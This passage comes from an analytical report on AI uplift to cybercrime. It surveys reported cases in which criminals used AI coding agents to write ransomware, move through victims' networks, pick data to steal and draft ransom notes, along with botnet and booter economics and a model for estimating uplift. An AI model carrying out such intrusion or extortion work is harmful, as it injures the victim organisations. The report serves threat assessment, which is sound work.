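A similar leak from The Gentlemen in May 2026 shows a much smaller core. The security firm Check Point counted roughly nine named operators around a single administrator, who builds the ransomware, handles the payouts and takes part in attacks. He built the panel, the private website the gang uses to run its business, in three days with AI coding assistants. But according to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), he told colleagues that someone still has to understand AI-written code and correct it by hand.

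Conti seems to have paid many of its intruders a wage, whereas The Gentlemen leaves most break-ins to affiliates who aren't on its staff, so the drop in staff from a hundred to nine shouldn't be credited to AI. *A Closer Look at The Gentlemen's Alleged Leak*, by the security firm LevelBlue, attributes the gang's quick growth to earlier experience of ransomware, existing relationships with affiliates and access to resources.

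### What the developer's share buys

According to Check Point, the industry standard in ransomware-as-a-service is 80% for the affiliate and 20% for the developer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that the security company Nord Security puts the affiliate's usual share at 70% to 80%. The ransomware group The Gentlemen attracts affiliates by offering 90%.

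These figures limit how much an affiliate can gain from AI-written ransomware. If he could get a program as good as the developer's from a model for free, he would keep the whole ransom instead of a share *s*, and his income from each ransom would rise by a factor of 1/*s*. An affiliate who now keeps 80% would earn 1.25 times as much from each ransom.

Even this assumes that victims would pay him as often, and as much, as they pay the gang. If a proportion *q* of victims pay the gang and *q′* would pay him working alone, he gains only if *q′* is greater than *s* × *q*. The table shows this calculation for a gang that one in four victims pays.

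| Affiliate's share | Greatest gain per ransom from working alone | Payment rate below which he loses by it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.43 times | 17.5% |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 20% |
| 90% | 1.11 times | 22.5% |

An affiliate who left The Gentlemen would therefore be worse off if just three in a hundred of the victims who would have paid the gang refused to pay him. That could easily happen, because the developer's share pays for more than the software. The Gentlemen advertises to affiliates versions for several operating systems, automated spreading through a network, and ways of disabling antivirus software, according to Emily Jia of the security firm ReliaQuest. Gangs also provide the leak site and a name that victims can look up. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, mentions that the Qilin gang has in-house legal services.

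One affiliate, a Russian-speaking criminal known as Azazel, tried to keep the developer's cut. He attacked more than two dozen organisations, published their data on his own leak site and kept the proceeds. But he went on using The Gentlemen's tools, negotiation channels and ransom note, according to ITPro's *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang*. He evidently still found the gang's services useful.

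The limit of 1.25 applies only to people a gang would accept as affiliates. A novice with no contacts may earn nothing from ransomware now, so a free program could in principle matter far more to him. But he can already get free programs, because the source code of the Babuk ransomware leaked in 2021, Conti's leaked in 2022, and the kit for building LockBit ransomware leaked later that year.

The limit also doesn't cover an affiliate who becomes a developer. The security firm Group-IB found that in July 2025 a criminal called hastalamuerte publicly accused Qilin of withholding a $48,000 commission. He is most likely the administrator of The Gentlemen, which takes 10% of its affiliates' ransoms. A sample of that gang's ransomware had appeared online five days before the accusation, so he had apparently started becoming a developer before he made the dispute public. If AI makes that step easier,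 as the three-day panel suggests, more developers will probably compete for the same affiliates. The affiliates' skills are harder to replace. Silent Push's *What Recent Reporting Gets Right About The Gentlemen RaaS* traces one affiliate through four ransomware brands in three years.

### Ransomware that a model wrote

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a seller in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware, which he advertised on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The program had sound key management and features for evading security products. Anthropic thought that he could not have built the difficult parts without Claude. If so, Claude greatly increased what the seller could do. It helped his customers much less, because they could already have used leaked code or joined a gang. The advertisement also doesn't prove that the program ever worked on a victim's network.

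The same month, the Slovak security firm ESET announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded their prototype to a public malware-scanning service while testing it. The program contains written instructions rather than finished attack code. When it runs, it sends them to a language model, which writes the scripts that search for, copy and encrypt files. In the laboratory it recognised between 63% and 96% of the sensitive files, depending on the type of machine, and a complete run cost about $0.70 at commercial prices. The researchers showed that the software side can run without a programmer present, but they didn't have to break into a real company or persuade one to pay.

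A real attacker went further in 2026. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) describes an AI agent that entered an exposed server through a known flaw, moved to another server and encrypted a database. Sysdig, the security firm that investigated, concluded that a model was running the attack because the code contained running commentary in plain English and the agent diagnosed and corrected its own failures very quickly.

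The first attack used throwaway scripts that encrypted some data and destroyed some. The operator returned weeks later with a purpose-built program, ENCFORGE, which encrypts data with a fresh key and then encrypts that key with a public one, as ransomware usually does. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence of stolen data, no leak site and no payment portal. The extortion side of this supposedly complete attack consisted of a ransom note with an e-mail address. It is not known whether anyone paid.

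### Agents inside the victim's network

Help with the operation would be more useful to a criminal than help with the software. In Anthropic's other case from August 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The agent collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen files. It also read the victims' financial accounts to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic did not publish what the victims paid, if anything, so it is unclear how well the amounts were chosen. *LLMs & Ransomware*, an assessment by the American security firm SentinelOne, concludes that a well-resourced gang could have managed every step without AI, but would have needed far more people.

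SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) gives the fullest record of affiliates using AI agents. The threat-intelligence company found seven exposed servers belonging to affiliates of the two gangs. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that one directory held 8,257 AI messages from 133 sessions. The affiliates had targeted an estimated 62 organisations. They wrote instructions for the agent for each victim and reviewed every step as it carried out the intrusion.

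The operators spent more than $23,920 on models, according to the news site Infobae (2026), or about $386 per organisation. The servers also held 46 encryption programs prepared for six victims, though SOCRadar did not confirm that all six attacks took place.

Someone who "reviewed every step" may be an experienced intruder who reads each proposal and rejects the bad ones, or a novice who approves everything and leaves the judgement to the agent. A count of messages can't distinguish the two, but their instructions sometimes can. Sophos, a British security company, recovered some instructions from the Aurora gang (which also spells its name Aur0ra). One operator told the agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something less likely to be detected, which is the sort of correction an inexperienced person wouldn't know to make.

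Aurora's agents started with a login and an objective, then mapped the network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little human input. In some networks they took control of the whole Windows domain. People still broke in and released the ransomware, as Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports. This lateral movement used to be a large part of the work for which gangs needed skilled affiliates, so automating it matters more than having a model write an encryption program.

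Gambit Security, which studied ten Aurora victims, found that most of the agent's commands failed at the first attempt and some never succeeded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026). Failures matter less when a machine does the retrying. Marius Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a September 2026 attack on a group of British schools in which investigators identified the agent from its timing. After each failure, a new command arrived within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the change was trivial or a complete rewrite. New tasks took minutes to arrive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026). Bitdefender, Baciu's employer, infers that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. Timing is indirect evidence, but a person would normally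 take longer to type a rewrite than a small correction.

Agents have also helped attackers identify what a victim cannot do without. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes two incidents involving a suspected affiliate of The Gentlemen. In one, the operator asked Claude Code which of a company's databases mattered most, and it picked out the live production database and the store of client documents. In the other, at an Australian energy utility, the operator's agent edited a firewall's settings, and the firewall then became unreachable. An experienced intruder would be wary of touching the firewall, because an outage alerts the defenders.

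An AI agent also doesn't make up for lacking a way into a victim's systems. According to IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026), an affiliate of Rhysida used an agent to scan hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for a particular flaw, with no confirmed success. He reached his actual victims through leaked passwords and a single unpatched program.

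These reports cover fewer independent cases than there are reports, because Gambit and another security firm, CloudSEK, apparently worked from the same exposed Aurora directory. Most of the evidence comes from criminals who left their servers open to the internet. Better-organised gangs may use agents more skilfully, or less, and investigators would be less likely to find out.

### Stealing without encrypting

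Some attackers do without encryption software. They copy the victim's data and demand money not to publish it. Infobae reports that criminals who work alone usually do this because it is simpler.

Extortion that relies only on stolen data requires no encryption program and no management of keys. The attacker doesn't have to destroy backups, since they don't protect against publication. Nor does he have to run a program on hundreds of machines at once or help victims who have paid but can't decrypt their files. He still has to get into the network, find data worth paying for, copy it out, negotiate, and launder the payment.

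If a novice has a 60% chance each of reaching the backups, releasing the ransomware across the network and having working decryption, he would manage all three about 22% of the time (0.6³). Skipping all three steps would therefore make him between four and five times as likely to get as far as a credible demand.

An attacker who only steals data has less leverage than one who also encrypts it, because the victim's business keeps running and nobody can prove that the thief has deleted his copy. Coveware found that 19% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025 when the attackers had only stolen data, compared with 23% across all its cases. On those figures, skipping encryption lowers the chance of payment by about a sixth, which is worthwhile for a novice but not for a gang that encrypts reliably. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of victims may differ in other ways.

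Agents suit this kind of extortion. The news site Cybernews found a server that belonged to an affiliate of The Gentlemen and held data from more than 30 companies. The affiliate typically gave his agent the address of a company's code repository with a username and password, and the agent did nearly everything else. It also wrote a report on how to pressure the victim and estimated what ransom the company might accept. Using the model cost between $0.40 and $4 per company, excluding servers and stolen passwords, according to ETN's *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla*.

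This affiliate may not have been a novice, although a cheap agent that needs only a password would seem to suit one. He may be the man CloudSEK calls Azazel, since his target systems, stolen credentials and way of connecting his agent to hacked machines closely resemble CloudSEK's description. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* reports that CloudSEK judged Azazel's most complicated intrusion to be well above the usual standard for affiliates.

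### The teenager with $800,000

In the best-known claim about a novice, Brandon Tirado, ReliaQuest's director of threat research, said his team had identified the head of one of the new gangs as an inexperienced teenager who had collected more than $800,000 in less than two weeks. Lily Hay Newman and Matt Burgess reported this in *Wired*'s newsletter Kernel Panic in autumn 2026, and other outlets, including Infobae, repeated it.

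Two victims paying the median of $400,000 would produce that sum. If one victim in four pays, that takes eight successful break-ins on average, and a lucky beginner might need fewer. So the money alone doesn't show that he could do it again. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official who now works for the anti-ransomware firm Halcyon, told *Wired* that she expects many of the new groups to burn out because they lack the experience and resources of established gangs.

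AI's role is harder to determine. Tirado credits AI with helping attackers set up their own gangs, but the published account gives no details of what a model did for this teenager. It also doesn't rule out that the teenager bought access or had an experienced partner. The British security firm NCC Group warns that new ransomware brands may include experienced affiliates and developers from older groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026).

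A teenage extortionist's age is weak evidence of whether he needed AI, because there were young extortionists before ChatGPT. Lapsus$, a group made up largely of teenagers, broke into Nvidia and Microsoft in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. It relied heavily on tricking or bribing people for access, and it stole data without encrypting it. Some of its members were very able, so they aren't a perfect comparison with somebody who has no experience.

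ReliaQuest could settle much of this by publishing the evidence. Until it does, the case justifies looking for novices who succeed with AI, but it is weak evidence that they are common.

### Faster, or different?

SentinelOne thinks language models accelerate ransomware without transforming it. Gangs work faster, in more languages and against more kinds of system, but no fundamentally new type of attack has appeared. Most of the 2026 cases came after SentinelOne wrote this, so they are a fair test of its view.

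It has held up well on technique. The agents used stolen passwords, known flaws and tools that human intruders already had. IBM, whose researchers found AI-generated malware in a real ransomware intrusion, also considers such malware technically unremarkable and thinks it mainly saves attackers time.

The word "accelerate" seems too weak for the effect on labour. When an agent takes over lateral movement and one person can supervise several intrusions, a gang needs fewer trained people for the same number of victims. SentinelOne accepts that barriers to entry are falling and that the extortionist in Anthropic's report needed far fewer people, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a transformation.

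In judging whether language models reduce the need for expertise, it matters more whether people are succeeding who would otherwise have failed. Most of the best-documented operators of 2026 used a gang's software, and several showed that they were competent. The ransomware seller Anthropic described is a clearer example of someone doing technical work beyond his ability, but his product was a substitute for ransomware that others could already rent or download. The teenager would be a much stronger counterexample if the details supported ReliaQuest's account.

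Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security firm TrendAI, agrees that the basic process has not changed but expects AI to revolutionise it in 2027. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), he thinks that agents that can quickly find and exploit weaknesses will make access cheap and let more groups into the business. That would remove one of the obstacles that stopped the Rhysida affiliate, but a newcomer would still have to convince victims that paying was worth it.

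## DDoS attacks: building a botnet and renting one

A DDoS attacker needs a great deal of traffic, most of which has to come from other people's machines, but he often doesn't need to convince anyone of anything. He can hijack the machines himself, which takes skill and constant maintenance, or pay somebody who already has the traffic, which takes almost no skill.

### What a botnet operator has to keep doing

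The operator first has to take over devices. Large botnets now consist mostly of cheap household equipment, such as cameras, video recorders, routers and TV boxes, that manufacturers rarely patch and owners rarely think about. A program searches the internet for devices with a particular weakness, such as an unchanged factory password, and infects them automatically. The hard part is finding a weakness that many devices share and that other criminals haven't already exploited on most of them. A novice who runs an old program mostly finds devices that somebody else already controls.

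Thousands of devices then have to receive orders at the same moment from servers that can handle the load and don't lead the police to the operator. If every device takes its orders from one address, seizing that address disables the botnet. Operators therefore keep spare servers and addresses, and have to replace them as hosting companies shut them down.

A botnet keeps losing devices because owners restart them or throw them away, and internet providers block them. Using the botnet speeds up these losses, because the victim of an attack can usually see the addresses of the devices that took part.

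Botnet operators compete for the same devices. A well-made bot removes competitors' programs and closes the weakness it used to get in, so that other bots can't use it. An operator whose bot doesn't do this loses devices to other botnets.

Finally, the operator has to keep control of the botnet after a takedown. When the police seize the control servers, the malicious program stays on the devices but no longer receives commands. Unless the operator has prepared a way to regain contact with the devices, they have to start again.

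### The arithmetic of upkeep

If a botnet gains *r* devices a day and loses a share *d* of its devices each day, its size levels off when losses equal gains, so *dN* = *r* and *N* = *r*/*d*. For example, a botnet that gains 5,000 devices a day and loses 10% of its devices each day levels off at 50,000. If each device can send 20 megabits a second, together they can send one terabit a second.

| Devices gained per day | Share lost per day | Size at which the botnet settles | Traffic at 20 megabits each |
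|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 50,000 | 1 terabit a second |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 2 terabits a second |
| 5,000 | 5% | 100,000 | 2 terabits a second |
| 2,500 | 10% | 25,000 | 0.5 terabits a second |
| 5,000 | 20% | 25,000 | 0.5 terabits a second |

Halving the rate at which a botnet loses devices does as much for its size as doubling its recruitment rate, which is why operators work hard to remove rival malware and keep their own on a device after it restarts.

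To stay at 50,000 devices, the operator has to replace one every 17 seconds. If recruiting stops, the botnet shrinks to 0.9ᵗ of its size after *t* days, so half the devices are gone in about a week and only about 2,100 are left after a month. Somebody who steals or buys a working botnet but can't maintain it can therefore launch powerful attacks for only a few days.

The same calculation shows why botnets come back. An operator who loses every device but can still recruit 5,000 a day will have a botnet half its former size in a week.

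Building and maintaining a real botnet is harder than the formula implies. Recruiting slows as the supply of vulnerable devices runs out, and losses jump when a manufacturer fixes a flaw or a big internet provider blocks the control servers.

### Mirai

Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote Mirai in 2016. They came out of the business of hosting servers for the game Minecraft, where hosts attacked each other's servers to win over players. Jha was studying computing at Rutgers University, and he and White ran a small company that sold protection against DDoS attacks. The three could program well and knew how floods of traffic worked from both the attacking and defending sides, though they weren't elite hackers.

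Mirai spread simply, by trying about 60 combinations of factory-set user names and passwords on any device it could reach. Once in, it removed competing malware. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. In September 2016 it hit the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with about 620 gigabits a second, one of the largest attacks seen at the time.

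At the end of that month Jha published the code on a hacking forum, apparently so that investigators who found it on his computer couldn't assume he had written it. Other people were using it within weeks. In October a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of the day in parts of the United States. In November a British operator tried to add Deutsche Telekom's routers to a botnet with a modified version of the code, but crashed about 900,000 of them instead and drew a lot of police attention. Jha and his two co-authors pleaded guilty in December 2017.

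After the release of Mirai's source code, operators no longer had to write a botnet program, but they still had to run one. The new operators competed for the same badly protected devices, and Antonakakis and colleagues saw the total number of infected devices fall to about 100,000 by February 2017. Mirai's descendants have remained in use for the ten years since, and many small operators have run them, but the record-breaking botnets have come from people who found new ways to recruit devices.

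### The record attacks of 2025 and 2026

In the last quarter of 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, stopped a flood that peaked at 31.4 terabits a second. According to CyberInsider, it was the largest attack anyone had publicly disclosed, and about 50 times the size of the one on Krebs. Cloudflare announced the record in its *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* and also reported that the number of DDoS attacks had more than doubled in 2025.

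Cloudflare links attacks of this size to botnets such as Aisuru. Akamai, which also absorbs such attacks, estimates that Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf, controlled between one and four million devices. If all those devices had taken part in the record attack, each would have sent between 8 and 31 megabits a second, so the model's figure of 20 megabits is about right.

A new recruiting method can give a botnet access to devices that earlier botnets couldn't reach, as it did for Kimwolf. A home router normally shields the devices behind it from the internet, so a program like the original Mirai can't reach them. The news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Aisuru's devices seeded Kimwolf in October 2025 and that the new botnet could infect devices inside home networks. In January 2026 the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf was using. The disclosure slowed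 the botnet's spread somewhat, but several other botnets then copied the method and targeted the same devices.

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted simultaneously against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Together they had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, Kimwolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000. The operators sold access to other criminals, some of whom demanded money from their victims.

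Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, one of the largest botnets in the world. Alaska Native News (2026) reports that US prosecutors had charged him in April and kept the complaint sealed until the arrest. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had already named him in February, after what it describes as a campaign of DDoS attacks and harassment against Krebs and a security researcher. If the charges are right, he was able to build a botnet of that size but drew attention to himself.

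The takedown's effect is hard to see in the attack counts. Cloudflare (2026) counted 130 attacks above one terabit a second in the first quarter of 2026, which was mostly before the takedown, and 805 in the second. The count fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare (2026) suggests may reflect the action against the four botnets. But if the takedown had been the main influence, the count should have dropped in April instead of rising sixfold in the second quarter.

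Other operators may have taken over the abandoned devices, or attackers may have changed their methods. Cloudflare also reports new botnets, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. It says that in August, ten years after Mirai first appeared, a Mirai-type botnet carried out an attack that lasted almost 50 hours.

### What a booter's customer buys

Hardly any of the people who order DDoS attacks build a botnet themselves. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that booters sell subscriptions starting at a few dollars, or around $20 a month for unlimited use. The unlimited plan costs about as much as a chatbot subscription. The customer pays, usually in cryptocurrency, and chooses a target. The flood typically lasts five to ten minutes.

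Many booters don't need a botnet, because they use reflection. They send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. Booters still have to maintain machines that can forge addresses and an up-to-date list of servers that will respond.

Vu and colleagues had unusually good data on the customers because the police redirected visitors from seized booters to a page the researchers ran. Only about 2% of the visits came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. These people were trying to commit a crime from their home connections. Many were young, and they used booters to knock opponents out of online games or to disrupt school exams.

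Researchers disagree about how much harm such customers can do. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) ordered attacks on their own network from several booters, received floods of more than a gigabit a second, and concluded that anybody could launch devastating attacks. Vu and colleagues think booters often can't bring down a major site but work well against home connections and unprotected servers.

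Both can be right, because the size of attack needed depends on the target. Cloudflare estimates that 100 megabits a second is enough to overwhelm an ordinary website. Five devices from the model could send that much. In the third quarter of 2026, 98% of the network-level attacks Cloudflare stopped were smaller than one gigabit a second, and 96% ended within ten minutes. It regards large numbers of short attacks as typical of booters. Such attacks could overwhelm an ordinary website, but they wouldn't trouble a bank that pays for protection.

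A case from Hunan province in China shows how little expertise a customer needs to launch a DDoS attack. In June 2026 a flood of traffic shut down a gaming company's website and servers. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Police Bust Botnet Attack Launched to Settle Private Grudge* (2026) reports that police arrested a suspect in July and that he confessed to buying the traffic because of a personal dispute with the company. More expertise might have helped him avoid arrest.

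### What happens when the police seize booters

Police have seized booters many times. In December 2018, the FBI took down 15 of them. Kopp and colleagues examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found that attacks dropped only temporarily after the takedown. One booter soon returned at a new address.

A larger operation began in December 2022, when the police seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Vu and colleagues found that 25 of the 48 returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the police seized 11 more, nine of which they had seized in December. All 11 came back, in a median of 42 hours. The first wave cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, and the second had very little effect. The overall effect lasted about six weeks at most.

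But visits to the returning sites were 80 to 90% lower than before the seizure, and some operators gave up. The police had also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law, so customers had reason to be suspicious of any new site.

Search advertisements seem to have worked better for a time, and they were much cheaper. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on advertisements telling people who searched for booters that using one was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Such a warning would hardly deter a professional criminal. If it works, it is because so many customers are beginners who look for booters through a search engine.

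The police now combine these methods. In April 2026 authorities in 21 countries took down 53 addresses and targeted more than 75,000 booter users, according to Cloudflare. As part of the same effort, American and Dutch agencies bought a new round of search advertisements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*. The FBI seized NightmareStresser in September. Its customers had launched or attempted hundreds of thousands of attacks since 2022, according to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (2026), so the service had survived several rounds of takedowns.

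### The boring work behind a booter

In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), Ben Collier and colleagues found that people who run booters spend most of their time maintaining servers, answering customers and replacing whatever has stopped working. One former operator lost interest after about a year. He said that creating the site had been easy, but supplying the attack power meant sitting at a screen for hours, searching for usable machines and filtering out the rest. Hughes and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, write that turning cybercrime into a service industry has produced a workforce that is often underpaid, bored and overworked.

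Some operators also buy their attack power from others. Vu and colleagues found that smaller booters automatically forward their customers' orders to larger ones. Of the automated orders that still arrived at the seized sites, 97% were addressed to ten suppliers. One account, probably a reseller's, kept ordering three-hour attacks for months after the seizures, apparently without noticing that the attacks were not taking place.

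An operator who rents his traffic, pays his bills and deals with complaints can get by without much technical skill, but he needs the patience to keep at it. Hughes and colleagues regard this sort of dull administration as one of the main obstacles to the growth of criminal businesses. People who worry that a chatbot will teach somebody to hack are usually thinking of a different obstacle, the lack of technical skill.

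### What a language model could change

A language model could change very little for a booter's customers, who can already buy an attack for a few dollars without understanding how it works. Any calculation of uplift should take this into account. A model might help them find parts of a website that fail under far less traffic than others, which the booter's standard attack won't find. That could matter against a protected site, but the standard attack is enough against a small unprotected one.

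The operator has more to gain from an agent, which could do the tedious work of watching the servers, replacing the ones that fail and answering customers at any hour. This could let one person run several services or keep running one they would otherwise have abandoned. It probably wouldn't make takedowns much less effective, because operators already return within a day or two. Their bigger problem is losing customers, and an agent can't easily persuade people that a new site isn't run by the police.

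An agent's effect on a botnet depends on how it changes *r* and *d*. An operator who used one to recruit twice as fast would end up with twice as many devices, if there were enough to recruit. But suppose 10,000 vulnerable devices become available each day and two equal operators share them. If both get the same agent, both search twice as fast, but each still gets 5,000 devices a day. The operator who had the better agent, or had it first, would gain an advantage, but the total amount of attack traffic might not grow much.

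The developer could add devices to the total by finding a weakness that nobody has used. A model can plausibly adapt Mirai's code, but amateurs have managed that since 2016. Discoveries like Kimwolf's way into home networks are much rarer. The Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic labelled GTG-10007 already had agents looking for unknown flaws in network appliances, and a similar search of cameras or TV boxes could make millions more devices available to botnets. This seems the most likely way for AI to produce a record-breaking attack. Even then, novices would benefit only indirectly, by renting a bigger botnet from somebody else.

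### The record of AI-assisted botnets

There is little public evidence that language models are helping attackers build botnets. The closest case is ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign that the security firm Oligo described in November 2025. The attackers took over exposed computing clusters that companies use for AI work and turned them into a botnet that spread by itself. The botnet mainly mined cryptocurrency, although it could also launch DDoS attacks. Oligo thought a language model had written some of the attackers' programs, based on their style. Style is weak evidence of who wrote a program, and the case doesn't show that the attackers needed the help.

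There is no comparable account for Aisuru, Kimwolf or the other record-breaking botnets. The Justice Department didn't mention AI when it announced the March takedown, and neither of Cloudflare's 2026 reports on DDoS attacks mentions attackers using language models. Murray and colleagues include a DDoS attack among their nine scenarios, but a model of what AI might do isn't evidence that somebody has used it in an attack.

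Hughes and colleagues searched forum discussions up to the end of 2025 and found no market for AI services that would run booters, administer botnets or spread infections. They consider this informative because people on these forums normally start selling a new tool or writing guides to it when it works. In the first half of 2026 they saw agents taking over dull administrative tasks, but their examples concern fake social media accounts and similar schemes, not DDoS attacks. They also point out that ordinary management software could already have automated much of the work.

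Their forums are open to anyone, and an established operator who had automated his business would have little reason to tell his competitors. The silence of companies like Cloudflare is even weaker evidence, because they see the traffic when it arrives, and it looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the program that sent it. Investigators learned how ransomware affiliates used agents because the affiliates left servers full of AI messages open to the internet. Police have seized control servers from four of the largest botnets ever built, and any similar records on them would be much better evidence than anything published so far.

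## How counterfactual uplift is defined and calculated

Ransomware affiliates, spies and customers of booters can buy or copy much of what they need. Any calculation of counterfactual uplift therefore has to start with the comparator, the help an attacker could get without AI.

### What attackers can already get

Some of this help is free, including leaked ransomware, ready-made scripts that circulate on criminal forums, and public tools that security testers use to check their clients' networks. Murray and colleagues point out that these tools often cover new flaws soon after the flaws become public. They also cite a 2023 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency. According to the report, code that exploits a critical flaw is usually available on criminal forums less than a week after the software company fixes the flaw, while one device in ten may still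 lack the fix four months later. So someone with no talent for finding flaws can often get a working exploit and find a victim for it.

The table lists prices for some common substitutes for skill. The prices for exploits, disguising services and mixing services are rough figures that Murray and colleagues gathered second-hand, so they may be out of date. The other prices are from 2025 and 2026.

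| What the attacker lacks | What he can use instead | Typical price |
|---|---|---|
| A ransomware program | Leaked code | Free |
| Ransomware with support and a known name | A gang's affiliate scheme | 10 to 30% of each ransom |
| Code that exploits a software flaw | Public testing tools, or a private seller | Free, or $10,000 to $50,000 |
| A way to disguise malware from security software | A subscription service | $50 to $250 a month |
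| A way into a company's network | An initial access broker | Under $500 for basic access |
| Traffic for a DDoS attack | A booter | About $20 a month |
| A way to hide where coins came from | A mixing service, which pools many people's coins | 1 to 3% of the sum |

Someone with $1,000, the budget at the lowest level of RAND's scale, could afford everything here except a private exploit, so price is evidently not what stops most would-be extortionists.

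### What money doesn't easily buy

Some of the experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted thought that the hardest barrier to becoming a ransomware affiliate is getting a gang to accept you, rather than anything technical. Gangs have good reason to worry that a stranger works for the police. Applicants to LockBit could gain its trust by paying a deposit of one bitcoin, but that has been worth tens of thousands of dollars in recent years, which is more than most beginners can afford.

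Sellers also save the best goods for people they know. According to the same experts, eight brokers offer 80% of the network access for sale, and some gangs buy access themselves and assign the better-defended targets to their better affiliates.

An attacker who lacks judgement can hire someone who has it. But an attacker who knows nothing about intrusions can't easily tell a skilled intruder from a fraud, and skilled intruders have little reason to work for him when a ransomware gang would let them keep 80% of each ransom.

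Safe cashing-out is similar. The fee is only 1 to 3%, but paying it doesn't guarantee that investigators can't trace the money, and a customer who gets cheated can't complain to anyone.

Different attackers therefore have different comparators. An affiliate with good contacts can get almost everything a model might offer from them. A teenager with no contacts has only free tools and whatever strangers will sell him. The same model could give the teenager far more uplift than the affiliate, so a single uplift figure would describe neither well.

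The comparator also changes over time. When a company is deciding whether to release a new model, the comparator should include the models attackers can already use. A new model might be far better than no AI but only slightly better than last year's models.

### From one attack to a year's harm

Murray and colleagues calculate the harm from one type of attack like this:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

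An actor can be one person or a whole gang. The chance of success is itself a product, with one probability for each step of the attack:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

Each of these probabilities is conditional, meaning the chance that a step works if the earlier ones did. This matters because the steps of an attack tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all companies are careless, and an intruder can complete two particular steps at any careless company but neither at a careful one. The intruder has a 50% chance of completing both steps, because if the first works, the company must be careless and the second will work too. Multiplying the overall success rates of the two steps, 0.5 by 0.5, would wrongly give 25%.

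### A worked example

If an attack has six steps with conditional probabilities of success of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, its overall probability of success is their product, about 4.5%. The bottleneck is the step with a probability of 0.3, which might be lateral movement.

| Change | Chance that the whole attack succeeds | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 4.5% | 1 |
| Help raises the 0.9 to 1.0 | 5.0% | 1.11 |
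| A paid service raises the 0.3 to 0.5 | 7.6% | 1.67 |
| AI raises the 0.3 to 0.6 | 9.1% | 2 |

Perfect help with the easiest step adds only a ninth to the attacker's chances, while imperfect help with the bottleneck doubles them.

The doubling applies only to an attacker who would otherwise have had no help. An attacker who could have used the paid service already had a 7.6% chance of success without AI, and AI raises it to 9.1%, so the counterfactual uplift is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. If half of all attackers can get the service and half can't, their average chance without AI is about 6%. The uplift calculated from that average is 1.5, which isn't correct for either group.

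The bottleneck can also change. Once AI has raised one step's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, the least reliable step is the one at 0.5. Even if a model made lateral movement certain, the whole attack would still have only a 15% chance of success.

### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI can help attackers. Efficacy uplift is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the chance without it. The figures of 2 and 1.2 in the example are both efficacy uplifts, with different comparators. Volume uplift is the number of attempts with AI across all actors, divided by the number without it. Target uplift is the ability to go after larger, richer or better-defended victims, and it has no simple equation.

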